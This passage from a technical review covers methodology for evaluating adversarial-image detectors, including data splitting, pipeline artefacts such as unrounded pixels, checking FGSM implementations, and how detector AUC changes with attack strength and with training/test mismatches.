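Using only the partners also has a drawback, because fragile images are not typical of the clean images an operator will receive. An evaluator can measure the selection effect by computing the AUC with the clean versions of the fooled images as positives and the clean versions of the rest as negatives. An AUC near 0.5 means the choice of clean images will make little difference. If the AUC is well above 0.5, the partners better measure the response to the attack, and the full set of clean images better measures the FPR in use.

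### Splitting by source image

An image used to train a detector shouldn't appear in its test set, in either clean or adversarial form. Osakabe and colleagues trained their detectors on 8,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, together with adversarial copies of them, and tested on the other 2,000 and their adversarial copies.

A common shortcut is to pool all 20,000 images, shuffle them and set aside a random 20% for testing. About 80% of the test images then have their partner in the training set, so the AUC may partly measure memorisation, with an effect that is hard to predict. A detector that memorises pictures may give an adversarial test image a low score because the clean version was in the training set. If there are several adversarial copies of each image, for example from different values of ε, a copy in the training set can instead raise the score of another copy in the test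 set.

If a detector compares images to a stored set of clean images, testing it on images from that set raises its AUC. In the kernel density formula given earlier, each stored image contributes exp(−distance²/σ²). A clean test image that is also in the stored set is at distance 0 from itself, so it contributes 1 to its own density. Its adversarial copy gets less from that stored image, so the clean image looks more normal by comparison than it would in use. A detector trained only on clean images therefore still needs separate test images.

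A detector trained on the same images as its classifier may raise too many false alarms on new images. Classifiers are usually more confident on images they were trained on, so the detector learns what clean images look like from unusually easy cases. Metzen and colleagues trained their detector this way, on 45,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set. They used the remaining 5,000 to choose between models, which kept all 10,000 images in the official test set for testing. Osakabe and colleagues avoided the problem by training the detector on images from the classifier's test set, but this left them with a fifth as many test images and so with standard errors about 2.2 times as large.

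Before running any attack, it is safest to assign each source image to one role: training the classifier, training the detector, choosing settings and the threshold, or testing. Every copy made later has the same role as its source, whatever the attack or ε. Near-duplicates, such as consecutive video frames, should be assigned the same role.

### Accidental clues

A detector can separate clean from adversarial images by a feature unrelated to fooling a classifier. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA represents each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, or components, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The last components had larger weights in their adversarial images than in clean images, where these weights are very small.

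Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced this on MNIST with their own attack and looked for the cause. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the border pixels are almost always exactly 0. The last components consist mostly of these pixels, and the last 74 of 784 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. The attack had made the border slightly brighter than 0. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

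Clipped FGSM leaves the same trace, because the speckle it adds to MNIST backgrounds extends to the border. The attack really does cause this trace, and a detector that uses it would catch plain FGSM on MNIST digits in practice. But we could infer little from this about how the detector would do on photographs, and an attacker could avoid changing the border.

Clues left by the evaluator's own code are worse, because a real attacker's images won't have them. Unrounded pixel values are one such clue that is easy to miss. On the 0 to 1 scale, every value from an 8-bit image file is a multiple of 1/255. Adding ε = 8/255 moves a value by exactly eight levels, but adding ε = 0.03 moves it by 7.65, so a pixel at level 100 ends up at 107.65, which no 8-bit file can contain. A detector could then reach an AUC of 1 just by checking for fractional levels.

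Kherchouche and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on MNIST, which is 76.5 levels. Without rounding, a background pixel raised by that much would be halfway between two levels. Compared with a change of 76.5 levels, half a level probably makes little difference to the natural scene statistics in their detector, but it could matter a great deal to a neural network that takes raw pixels.

Code that truncates instead of rounding creates a different clue. If a pixel starts at 100, truncation turns an increase to 107.65 into 107 and a decrease to 92.35 into 92. Upward changes become seven levels and downward changes eight, so the adversarial images get darker by half a level on average. Truncation can also cause errors at ε = 8/255, because a small arithmetic error can turn 108 into 107.99999, which truncates to 107.

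File formats and preprocessing can also differ between the classes. ImageNet photographs are JPEGs, and JPEG compression discards fine detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If the evaluator saves the adversarial copies as new JPEGs, they have been compressed twice and the clean images only once. The second compression may also weaken the attack. It is also common for one program to resize the clean images and another to resize the images before the attack. A detector trained on such data may learn to recognise the resizing method.

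### Checks for accidental clues

The first precaution is to send both classes through the same steps, including clean images that are already on disk:

1. Clip every value to the valid range and round it to the nearest of the 256 levels.
2. Save every image in the same lossless format, such as PNG, with the same code.
3. Reload every image with one function and apply the same preprocessing.
4. Run the classifier on the reloaded images and decide again which attacks succeeded.

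The last step is necessary because rounding can undo an attack. A change of less than half a level disappears, and somewhat larger changes may no longer alter the prediction.

The next check is to run the whole attack program with ε = 0. The "adversarial" images should then be identical to the clean ones, and a detector that scores each image independently and without randomness must have an AUC of exactly 0.5. Any other AUC means the program changes images in some way besides the attack. Metzen and colleagues included a control of this kind, an adversary that leaves the input unchanged, and their detector performed at chance.

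A control group with random noise tests whether the detector responds to FGSM specifically or to noise in general. For each source image, the evaluator adds ε or −ε to each value at random, with equal probability, then clips, rounds and saves the result in the same way as the other images. These images have almost the same amount of change as the FGSM images, but the signs don't depend on the classifier. Suppose the detector has an AUC of 0.95 for FGSM images against clean ones. If its AUC for noisy images against clean ones is 0.94, it's mostly a noise detector, and grainy photographs taken in poor light will probably set it off. If the AUC for noisy images is 0.55, the detector responds to something specific to FGSM. A third AUC, for FGSM images against noisy ones, measures how well the detector tells an attack from harmless noise of the same size.

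Finally, the evaluator can see how well a trivial detector does on the same test set. Useful scores for this take a line or two of code:

| Trivial score | What a high AUC would reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of values that aren't multiples of 1/255 | Missing rounding |
| Largest distance of any value outside 0 to 1 | Missing clipping |
| Average brightness of the border pixels | The MNIST border clue |
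| Average difference between neighbouring pixels | Noise that is obvious without any knowledge of the classifier |

The first two should have an AUC of 0.5 once the images have gone through the common steps. The other two may stay high, since FGSM brightens MNIST borders and adds noise. In that case, the trivial AUC is the baseline. An AUC of 0.98 from a complicated detector is little improvement if the average difference between neighbouring pixels already gives 0.97.

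### Checking that the attack works

FGSM takes only a few lines of code, but published implementations have been wrong. DEEPSEC, a platform published in 2019 for testing many attacks and defences in the same way, reported that FGSM at ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale fooled its MNIST classifier only 30.4% of the time. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, attacked the same classifier with a new implementation and fooled it 66% of the time.

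An error like this can change a detector's AUC considerably. If a detector has an AUC of 0.95 on successful attacks and 0.60 on failed ones, the mixture rule gives an AUC over all perturbed images of 0.71 at a success rate of 30.4% and 0.83 at 66%. In practice the two component AUCs would also change, because the faulty attack produces different images.

An unfinished draft of the critique describes how Carlini tracked the problem down, and the same steps work for any suspicious result:

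1. He ran the platform's own code as its instructions describe and got 38.3%, which already differed from the published figure.
2. He copied the classifier's weights into a second software framework and confirmed that the two versions gave the same predictions, with the same confidence, on every training and test image.
3. He attacked the copy with the FGSM implementation in the CleverHans library, which fooled it 61% of the time.
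4. He saved those images and ran the original classifier on them, and again it got 61% wrong.

The last step rules out the possibility that the copied classifier was simply easier to fool. The draft doesn't identify the bug.

Another warning sign was that the success rate varied between runs. When Carlini ran the platform's FGSM code 16 times, the rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Standard FGSM has no randomness, so every run on the same classifier and images should give the same result. Even drawing 1,000 new images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Leaving dropout on while computing the gradient can cause this kind of variation, although there is no evidence that it did here.

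Papernot and colleagues offer CleverHans partly to protect against weak attack code, which can make a defence look better than it is. An evaluator can also check the images without a second library. The largest change to any reloaded value should be ε, nearly all values in a photograph should have changed by that amount, and the classifier's loss should have risen on most images. FGSM should also fool an undefended classifier far more often than random noise of the same size. If it doesn't, the gradient signs are probably wrong, for example because the code used the wrong labels.

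The critique also shows how selecting successes can distort a comparison. DEEPSEC tested defended classifiers only on images that had fooled an undefended one. Against one defended classifier, a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class succeeded 39% of the time and its iterative version 16.3%, so the weaker attack looked stronger. But only 134 of the 1,000 one-step images had fooled the undefended classifier, compared with all 1,000 of the iterative ones, so the rates correspond to about 52 and 163 images. Carlini calls the percentages incomparable, since nobody knows how the other 866 one-step images would have done against the defended classifier.

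### A test set without clean images

Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), published in 2018, detects adversarial images in face recognition. It makes a second version of the classifier in which neurons linked to recognisable features, such as the eyes and nose, have more influence and other neurons have less. AmI flags an image if the two versions identify the face as different people. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) found that AmI's original test set contained only adversarial images.

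Without clean images, FPR and AUC can't be computed, and a detector that flags every image gets a perfect result. AmI was at real risk of this because lowering a setting called β boosts the chosen neurons more strongly, which makes the two versions of the classifier more likely to disagree about any image. The original paper reported that AmI detected 91% of FGSM images. Ma and Ye got 66% at the default β of 60, and reached 91% only by lowering β to 12. To match the published results for the other attacks, they needed values between 8 and 19, depending on the attack. An operator can't choose β this way because they don't know in advance which attack they will face.

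To test the effect of a low β, Ma and Ye ran AmI with β = 5 on 6,705 images from the CW attack. It flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the face classifier and 4,948 of the 5,385 that hadn't, or 92%. They count the latter as false positives because they treat any image the classifier gets right as benign. But these images appear to be failed attacks rather than untouched photographs, so the 92% could equally be a detection rate for failed attacks. We would need to score clean faces at the same β to tell whether AmI detected the attack or flagged nearly everything.

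## How AUC changes with attack strength

Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. FGSM shifts that sum in proportion to ε, while the clean scores don't change. If the shift is the same for every image, the separation d in the normal model also grows in proportion to ε. Detector A in the table works this way. Detector B has the same separation at ε = 8/255, but its d grows in proportion to the square root of ε.

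| ε | A: d | A: AUC | B: d | B: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.5 | 0.638 | 1.41 | 0.841 |
| 2/255 | 1 | 0.760 | 2 | 0.921 |
| 4/255 | 2 | 0.921 | 2.83 | 0.977 |
| 8/255 | 4 | 0.998 | 4 | 0.998 |

An evaluation at 8/255 alone would show no difference between A and B, although B is much better at 1/255. The true positive rate changes even more than the AUC. At 1% FPR, A catches 95% of the attacks at 8/255 but 3% of those at 1/255. An AUC at one ε is therefore of little use for judging a detector unless we know something about the shape of the curve. Real detectors may not follow either curve, and for some the AUC falls as ε rises.

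### Detectors that improve with a larger step

Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to a 32-layer ResNet classifier for CIFAR-10, at a point where the features still had the image's full 32 by 32 resolution. They tested FGSM at ε = 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, and a larger ε generally lowered the classifier's accuracy and made the images easier to detect. Across all their attacks, the detector was more than 80% accurate whenever the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%, and more than 90% accurate whenever it fell below 10%.

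These figures are accuracies, not AUCs, and they include attacks that failed to fool the classifier. Fewer attacks fail at larger ε, so by the mixture rule the detector could look better even if its performance on successful attacks had not changed.

A low point on the curve can also come from the detector's training. On ten ImageNet classes, Metzen and colleagues got at least 85% detection accuracy in every setting except an iterative L2 attack with the smallest of three step limits, where the detector did no better than chance. But a detector trained on the largest limit reached 78% on that same attack, so the images were detectable and the first detector had failed to learn the pattern in training.

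*Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (Ko and Lim, 2021) measures AUC at several attack strengths for an MNIST detector trained only on clean images. The detector computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the pixels, which gives a map of the pixels that matter most to the prediction. Ten small autoencoders, one per digit, learn to reconstruct the maps of clean images. The detector's score is the reconstruction error from the autoencoder for the predicted digit, on the theory that an attack produces an unusual map. The paper averages the AUC over the ten digits and counts only perturbed images that changed the predicted class.

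| ε | Images fooled, of 70,000 | Success rate | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5,797 | 8% | 0.930 |
| 0.10 | 22,649 | 32% | 0.958 |
| 0.15 | 39,524 | 56% | 0.969 |
| 0.20 | 51,191 | 73% | 0.973 |
| 0.25 | 57,272 | 82% | 0.978 |
| 0.30 | 60,287 | 86% | 0.981 |

The paper's main text claims an average AUC above 0.95 for FGSM at ε = 0.05, but in its detailed results the AUC is 0.930 at that strength and first exceeds 0.95 at ε = 0.10. The detailed results are probably more reliable.

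The AUC rises with ε, but much more slowly than for detector A. In the normal model, an AUC of 0.930 corresponds to a separation of d = 2.09 and an AUC of 0.981 to d = 2.94, so a sixfold increase in ε raised the separation by only about 40%. This may be partly because each row describes different images. At ε = 0.05 the AUC covers only the 8% of images that were easiest to fool, and some of these may have had unusual maps before the attack.

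PGD gives a cleaner comparison because it fooled the classifier on more than 99% of the images at every ε from 0.15 upwards, so the set of images is nearly the same at each ε. Doubling ε over that range raised the average AUC only from 0.9960 to 0.9963, because the autoencoders were already close to the maximum AUC of 1.

Ko and Lim attacked all 70,000 MNIST images, including the 60,000 used to train the classifier and the autoencoders, but took their clean images only from the 10,000 test images. This mismatch makes the exact values of these AUCs less certain. It is the same at every ε, so it probably has less effect on whether AUC rises or falls as ε increases.

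### Detectors that get worse with a larger step

The opposite pattern appears in results by Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert (2019), in *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples*. Their detector makes several distorted copies of an image, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of brightness levels. It joins the classifier's predictions for these copies into one long vector, γ(x), and compares that with the average vector μ for training images of the predicted class:

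similarity = γ(x)·μ / (‖γ(x)‖ ‖μ‖).

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is close to 1 for a typical clean image and should be lower for an adversarial one, so it has to be reversed to fit the convention that a higher score means a more suspicious image. Cennamo and colleagues compared the detector with feature squeezing, using the same two distortions for both.

The paper labels its FGSM results FGSM1 and FGSM4. It defines FGSM1 as ε = 0.01, so FGSM4 should mean 0.04, although readers could easily mistake the labels for steps of 1/255 and 4/255. The paper doesn't state the pixel scale. On a 0 to 1 scale, the two values would be about 2.6/255 and 10.2/255, on either side of the usual 8/255. In CW, the setting κ controls how strongly the classifier must favour the wrong class.

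| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Classifier accuracy | Average confidence | Feature squeezing AUC | Cennamo and colleagues' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 13.3% | 45% | 0.823 | 0.966 |
| CW, κ = 0.5 | 13.2% | 56% | 0.866 | 0.956 |
| CW, κ = 0.9 | 13.2% | 64% | 0.895 | 0.953 |
| DeepFool | 14.0% | 45% | 0.822 | 0.970 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 21.1% | 75% | 0.889 | 0.842 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 12.7% | 79% | 0.749 | 0.675 |

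When ε quadrupled, the AUC fell by 0.14 for feature squeezing and by 0.17 for the new detector. The new detector has a higher AUC than feature squeezing on all the CW and DeepFool images, by as much as 0.15, but a lower one on both sets of FGSM images. Cennamo and colleagues also tested both detectors on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. The AUC fell further there, from 0.937 to 0.736 for feature squeezing and from 0.925 to 0.741 for the new detector.

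Failed attacks probably don't explain the fall in AUC. The traffic-sign classifier still got 42% of the images right at ε = 0.01, compared with 21% at ε = 0.04, so the weaker attack failed more often. The paper leaves unclear whether the AUCs include failed attacks, but if they do, the failures would normally lower the AUC more for the weaker attack.

### Reading the noise and testing the prediction

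Both patterns could hold if the detectors measure different things. A detector that measures noise in the image should detect a larger step more easily. Feature squeezing and the detector of Cennamo and colleagues test whether the prediction changes when the image is distorted. A larger step may move the image so far past the decision boundary that the distortion no longer brings it back, so the wrong prediction looks as stable as a correct one.

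A detector can score an image by squeezing it and adding up the absolute changes in the classifier's class probabilities. If the only classes are cat and truck, a small FGSM step might make the classifier 60% confident that an image of a cat shows a truck. If squeezing brings this back to 10%, each probability changes by 0.5 and the score is 1.0. If a larger step raises the confidence to 95% and squeezing still brings it back to 10%, the score rises to 1.7. But if the step is too large for squeezing to undo and the confidence only drops from 95% to 93%, the score is 0.04, which is lower than many clean images would get. The AUC of such a detector could therefore rise with ε at first and then fall.

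This explanation still needs to be tested. The results for CW already rule out its simplest form, in which a more confident wrong prediction is always harder for feature squeezing to detect. Raising κ increased the classifier's average confidence from 45% to 64%, but the AUC of feature squeezing also rose, from 0.823 to 0.895. Confidence hardly changed between the two FGSM settings, yet the AUC dropped by 0.14. The performance of feature squeezing seems to depend on whether the distortion can undo the attack.

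Cennamo and colleagues tested feature squeezing on CIFAR-10. When they only reduced the number of brightness levels, the AUC was 0.880 on CW images but 0.526, close to chance, on FGSM images at ε = 0.04. When they only smoothed the images, the AUC on the same FGSM images was 0.762. A larger step pushes more pixels across a rounding threshold, so reducing the number of levels undoes less of the attack.

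They also repeated the tests with classifiers trained on FGSM images at ε = 0.04. If such a classifier resists being pushed across the boundary, the AUC should depend less on ε. For feature squeezing, the drop in AUC between the two FGSM settings did shrink, from 0.201 to 0.028 on traffic signs and from 0.140 to 0.073 on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-10 it shrank mainly because the weaker attack had become harder to detect, which the explanation doesn't predict. Adversarial training changes too much else about a classifier for these results to be a reliable test of the explanation.

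Other indirect evidence comes from Granese and colleagues, who tested feature squeezing and *MagNet*, which relies partly on reconstruction error, on a wide range of attacks. Their L∞ attacks had limits from about 0.03 to 0.5, so most of them allowed far larger changes than the L2 attacks. With attacks that maximise the usual cross-entropy loss, the average AUCs on CIFAR-10 were:

| Detector | L2 attacks | L∞ attacks |
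|---|---|---|
| *MagNet* | 0.523 | 0.792 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.874 | 0.730 |

*MagNet* did better on the larger changes and feature squeezing did worse, as expected from the explanation. On MNIST, however, both did better on the L∞ attacks. The two groups also contain different attacks, so the size of the changes isn't the only difference.

Granese and colleagues report results by ε for two supervised detectors, one based on natural scene statistics and the other on kernel density and dropout uncertainty. Under an L2 version of PGD on CIFAR-10, some of the results were:

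| ε (L2) | Success rate | Scene statistics AUC | Kernel density and uncertainty AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 39% | 0.495 | 0.590 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 0.559 | 0.542 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 0.683 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.844 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.968 | 0.998 |

The scene-statistics detector's AUC rises with each increase in attack strength, while the other detector's AUC falls before it rises. The fall may come from the choice of images, since only successful attacks count and the weakest attack succeeds mostly on fragile images. Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 barely changes the success rate but increases both AUCs by about 0.3, so the attack becomes much easier to detect.

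The detectors' training may exaggerate the rise in AUC. Both were trained on L∞ PGD images at ε = 0.03125, which allows a Euclidean change of up to 0.03125 × √3,072 ≈ 1.73 on a CIFAR-10 image. The test attacks with ε near 2 may therefore resemble the training attack more closely than the weaker attacks do.

In the same experiments, ε was an upper limit that an attack did not have to reach. When PGD was used to make the classifier as unsure as possible, the kernel-density detector's AUC was 0.771 at ε = 1, 1.5 and 2, probably because the classifier's uncertainty peaked before the attack reached the limit. FGSM always uses the full ε, so its curve of AUC against ε is easier to interpret.

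To test this explanation directly, an evaluator would score the same FGSM images at each ε with a noise detector and with feature squeezing, which is prediction-based, and record whether each image's squeezed copy returns to the original class. If the explanation is right, the AUC of feature squeezing should fall at the values of ε where fewer copies return, while the noise detector's AUC should keep rising. If the AUC of feature squeezing falls even for images whose copies do return, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

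### Is 8/255 too easy?

RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers hardened against attack, and its best-known test on CIFAR-10 uses AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that this setting is unrealistically strong, because a simple detector catches nearly all the attacked images. Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into coarse and fine wave patterns. It passes the strength of each pattern to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

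Their argument is about AutoAttack, but they also tested FGSM at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed none of the FGSM or AutoAttack images, but it missed 53% of DeepFool images and 43% of CW images. All the miss rates are multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests about 300 adversarial test images, so the true miss rate for FGSM or AutoAttack could still be about 1%.

Lorenz and colleagues also report the undetected rate (success rate times miss rate), under another name. The table shows it for AutoAttack on CIFAR-100. The last column is calculated from the published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

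| ε | Success rate | Miss rate | Undetected rate | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 4/255 | 99.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 16% |
| 2/255 | 97.3% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 30% |
| 1/255 | 73.7% | 23.3% | 17.2% | 40% |
| 0.5/255 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 14.2% | 47% |

A step of 1/255 is the best of these settings for the attacker. Examples made with a larger step fool the classifier more often, but they rarely get past the detector. A smaller step makes detection less likely, but the examples then rarely fool the classifier.

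The implied FPRs suggest that a small step helps the attacker more than the undetected rates indicate. At ε = 1/255, the detector kept its miss rate to 23% only by flagging about 40% of the clean images. With a threshold that kept the FPR at 1%, it would miss far more. One detector with one threshold could hardly produce FPRs that vary so much across the five rows, so Lorenz and colleagues must have trained or adjusted the detector separately for each ε.

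The ease of detecting attacks at 8/255 matters little for RobustBench, which measures how often hardened classifiers make mistakes, but it matters more when that setting is used to grade detectors. In his doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, Lorenz tested four detectors on CIFAR-10 FGSM images at 8/255. Their AUCs all lay between 0.989 and 1.000, which left almost no room for the detectors to differ. On DeepFool images, the AUCs of the same four ranged from 0.760 to 0.962.

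But 8/255 isn't easy for every detector. Both of Cennamo and colleagues' detectors had AUCs below 0.75 on the stronger of their FGSM attacks, which was slightly larger than 8/255 if pixels were scaled from 0 to 1. The setting seems easy for detectors that read the noise, provided they have trained on similar attacks.

Image size also affects AUC, more on some datasets than others. On FGSM images of celebrity faces at 8/255, the Fourier detector in Lorenz's thesis had an AUC of 0.782 at 32 by 32 pixels, 0.863 at 64 by 64 and 0.9997 at 128 by 128. The change to each pixel value was the same, but the largest images had 16 times as many changed values to detect as the smallest. On reduced ImageNet images at the same three sizes, the AUC rose only from 0.979 to 0.990.

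FGSM's success rate depends heavily on the classifier, even at a fixed ε. At ε = 8/255, FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier of Lorenz and colleagues 95% of the time. The classifier in Lorenz's thesis had the same architecture but higher accuracy on clean images (96% instead of 87%), and FGSM fooled it only 51% of the time. The Fourier detector missed no FGSM images with either classifier, which makes sense because it uses only the image. A detector can therefore have an AUC close to 1 even when the attack fails half the time.

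### Measuring the whole curve

Lorenz plots the success rate of FGSM and the AUC of the Fourier detector against ε on one graph, and notes that attacks with a very small ε rarely fool the classifier and are hard to detect. Any evaluation can use the same layout and add the classifier's accuracy.

1. Fix the classifier, the source images and the rule for a successful attack.
2. Choose a grid of ε values. For photographs, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 of 255 is a reasonable start. For MNIST, 0.05 to 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale covers the usual range.
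3. Add the ε = 0 check described earlier.
4. At each ε, attack the same source images and report the classifier's accuracy, the success rate, and the AUC for all perturbed images and for successes alone.
5. If the AUC is close to 1 at the smallest ε, or still changing quickly at the largest, extend the grid.

8-bit image files can't store pixel changes smaller than 1/255, so smaller steps don't belong among the attack strengths tested on those images. The 0.5/255 row in the AutoAttack table therefore describes an attack on unrounded pixel values.

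The attacks must also be the same at every attack strength. Granese and colleagues pool several L∞ attacks at each ε but include CW only at 0.3125. The AUC of their kernel-density detector is 0.844 at ε = 0.25, 0.478 at 0.3125 and 0.774 at 0.5. The drop at 0.3125 probably comes from adding CW, although in a graph it would look like an effect of strength.

The AUC on successes can fall even when no image has become harder to detect. Suppose FGSM fools 400 images at 2/255, and the detector has an AUC of 0.95 on them. At 8/255, FGSM fools the same 400 images, on which the AUC is still 0.95, and 400 others, on which it is 0.75. The AUC on successes is now 0.85. To separate this effect from a real change, the evaluator can compute the AUC on only those images that the attack fools at every ε on the grid. These images are easier to fool than most, so the evaluator should report their curve alongside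 the main one.

The paired bootstrap described earlier also works for a whole curve of AUC against ε if each draw of a source image includes its adversarial copies at every ε. It then gives an interval for each AUC and for the change in AUC between two values of ε.

A table with the same columns should state whether the detector was trained once or retrained at each ε, because the two procedures measure different things. It should also give the undetected rate at a fixed FPR, with the threshold set on separate clean images. An attacker can choose ε, so the highest undetected rate on the grid matters more than the rate at 8/255. For the Fourier detector on CIFAR-100, the highest rate is at least 17%, while the rate at 8/255 is 0.3%.

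## How AUC depends on what the detector was trained on

When researchers retrain a detector at every ε, they test each version at the ε it was trained on. An operator usually has one detector, trained on attacks chosen beforehand, which may later face a different ε, a different attack, a new classifier or images from a new source. These four mismatches can lower AUC by very different amounts, so it is best to test them one at a time.

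| Mismatch | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| ε | FGSM at 8/255 | FGSM at 2/255 |
| Attack | FGSM at 8/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
| Classifier | FGSM against the old classifier | FGSM against its replacement |
| Dataset | FGSM on CIFAR-10 | FGSM on photographs of the same classes from another source |

### The train-by-test grid

A train-by-test grid has one row for each set of training images and one column for each set of test images. For FGSM with perturbation sizes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, the evaluator trains one detector at each size and tests all four detectors on the same four test sets, which gives 16 AUCs. Only the four AUCs on the diagonal come from detectors tested at the perturbation size they were trained on.

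Many papers report only the diagonal, where each detector is tested on the attack it was trained on. A table with an AUC of 0.99 for each of five attacks then describes five detectors, though it can look like the results of one good detector. An operator would have to know the attack in advance to pick the right one. Running all five and raising an alarm whenever any of them does would avoid the choice, but if each has an FPR of 1%, the combined FPR could be as high as 5%.

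Comparing AUCs within a column shows the effect of a mismatch most clearly, because all the detectors in a column are tested on the same images. Along a row, the test sets also differ in difficulty. If a detector trained at 8/255 has an AUC of 0.99 at 8/255 and 0.80 at 1/255, the drop may only mean that smaller changes are harder to detect. If a detector trained at 1/255 also gets 0.80 at 1/255, the mismatch has not lowered the AUC. Small differences within a column mean little unless the detector in each row is trained several times.

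### Training and testing at different ε

Metzen and colleagues made grids of this kind for FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, with ε from 1 to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. Detectors trained at a large ε did poorly at a small ε, but those trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at a large ε. They found roughly the same pattern on their ten ImageNet classes, where ε was 2, 4 or 6.

AUCs on the diagonal are usually flattering, but the L2 version of BIM on ImageNet was an exception because the detector trained at the attack's smallest limit failed to learn the pattern. When a diagonal cell is the lowest in its column, training may have failed, which is worth checking before concluding that the attack is hard to detect.

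These grids contain accuracies, which depend on the threshold as well as the score. The threshold alone could produce the same asymmetry. For example, a detector's scores could follow the normal model, with the clean and adversarial averages 1 standard deviation apart at ε = 1/255 and 4 apart at ε = 4/255. The score is the same whichever ε the detector is trained on, but training places the threshold halfway between the two averages. The threshold is therefore 0.5 standard deviations above the clean average after training at 1/255, and 2 above it after training at 4/255.

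| | Tested at 1/255 | Tested at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained at 1/255 | 69% | 85% |
| Accuracy, trained at 4/255 | 57% | 98% |
| AUC, either way | 0.760 | 0.998 |

The detector trained at the larger ε has close to chance accuracy on the smaller step because its threshold is too high, while the one trained at the smaller ε still does fairly well on the larger step. Training has no effect on the AUC here. Real detectors trained at different ε also learn different scores, so a grid of AUCs would probably show some loss, but we can't tell how much from accuracies.

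Setting every detector's threshold to give the same FPR on clean images removes the part of the asymmetry that comes from the threshold. A grid of AUCs shows whether the ranking of images has changed, and a grid of TPRs at 1% FPR beside it shows whether the detector still catches attacks at a usable threshold.

The results of Metzen and colleagues support using a small ε when training on only one value, as long as the training succeeds. Training on a mixture of values may be safer, but testing at any of those values then doesn't show how the detector handles an ε it wasn't trained on. The evaluator therefore needs at least one test ε outside the training range, preferably below it.

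### Training and testing on different attacks

A grid of attacks needs a rule for choosing the strength of each. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues used the smallest ε at which the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. This makes the attacks similar in their effect on the classifier, although one may change the pixels much more than another. The results differed between the two datasets:

| Trained on | CIFAR-10 | Ten ImageNet classes |
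|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Poor on BIM | Good on L∞ BIM |
| BIM | Good on FGSM, fairly good on DeepFool | Good on FGSM, for L∞ BIM |
| DeepFool | Poor on the other attacks | Good on all the other attacks |

A detector trained on either the L∞ or L2 version of an attack also worked well on the other version on CIFAR-10. Fidel and colleagues summarize this work as finding accuracy of 0.79 to 0.97, averaging 0.87, when the training and test attacks matched, and much lower accuracy when they differed.

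FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε, which could explain why training on BIM prepared a detector for FGSM but not the reverse. A detector trained only on FGSM images can rely on this regularity. BIM, as Metzen and colleagues ran it, took ten steps of one brightness level each, so a pixel value could change by any amount between −ε and ε. A detector trained on BIM has to use some other feature, which FGSM images may also have. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why FGSM training did carry over to BIM on ImageNet.

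Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. They count DeepFool as relatively strong, so their conclusion fits the ImageNet results, but on CIFAR-10 the detectors trained on DeepFool transferred badly. One possible reason is that those detectors branched off a later layer of the classifier than the others did, so the DeepFool row of the CIFAR-10 grid differs from the other rows in where the detector was attached as well as in its training images. On ImageNet, every detector branched off at the same point, and DeepFool was limited to changes of 6 brightness levels, which may have made its images more like those of the other attacks. A grid is easier to interpret if only the training images change from row to row.

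### How different is a held-out attack?

Fidel and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a large drop in AUC on attacks a detector wasn't trained on. Their detector uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of a network contributed to a prediction. For CIFAR-10, they compute the contribution of each of the 64 units in the classifier's next-to-last layer to each of the ten classes. A small neural network then learns to separate clean from adversarial images using these 640 numbers.

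The detector was first trained and tested on the same attacks. It was then trained on all the attacks except one and tested on the one left out, and this was repeated for each attack.

| Dataset | AUC, attacks seen in training | AUC, attack left out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.966 | 0.965 |
| MNIST | 0.967 | 0.973 |

Fidel and colleagues take this as evidence that SHAP values capture an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. That may be right, but the training data still included attacks similar to the ones they left out. They defined an attack as a combination of an algorithm and a distance, so when they left out PGD with one distance, PGD with another could remain. BIM and PGD remained when they left out FGSM, and Metzen and colleagues had already found on CIFAR-10 that a detector trained on BIM generalizes to FGSM.

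The attacks were also all targeted. The paper's procedure aims each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class and keeps only the images that the classifier assigns to that class. A detector trained on such images might do worse on untargeted FGSM, which stops after one step, whatever class the classifier then assigns.

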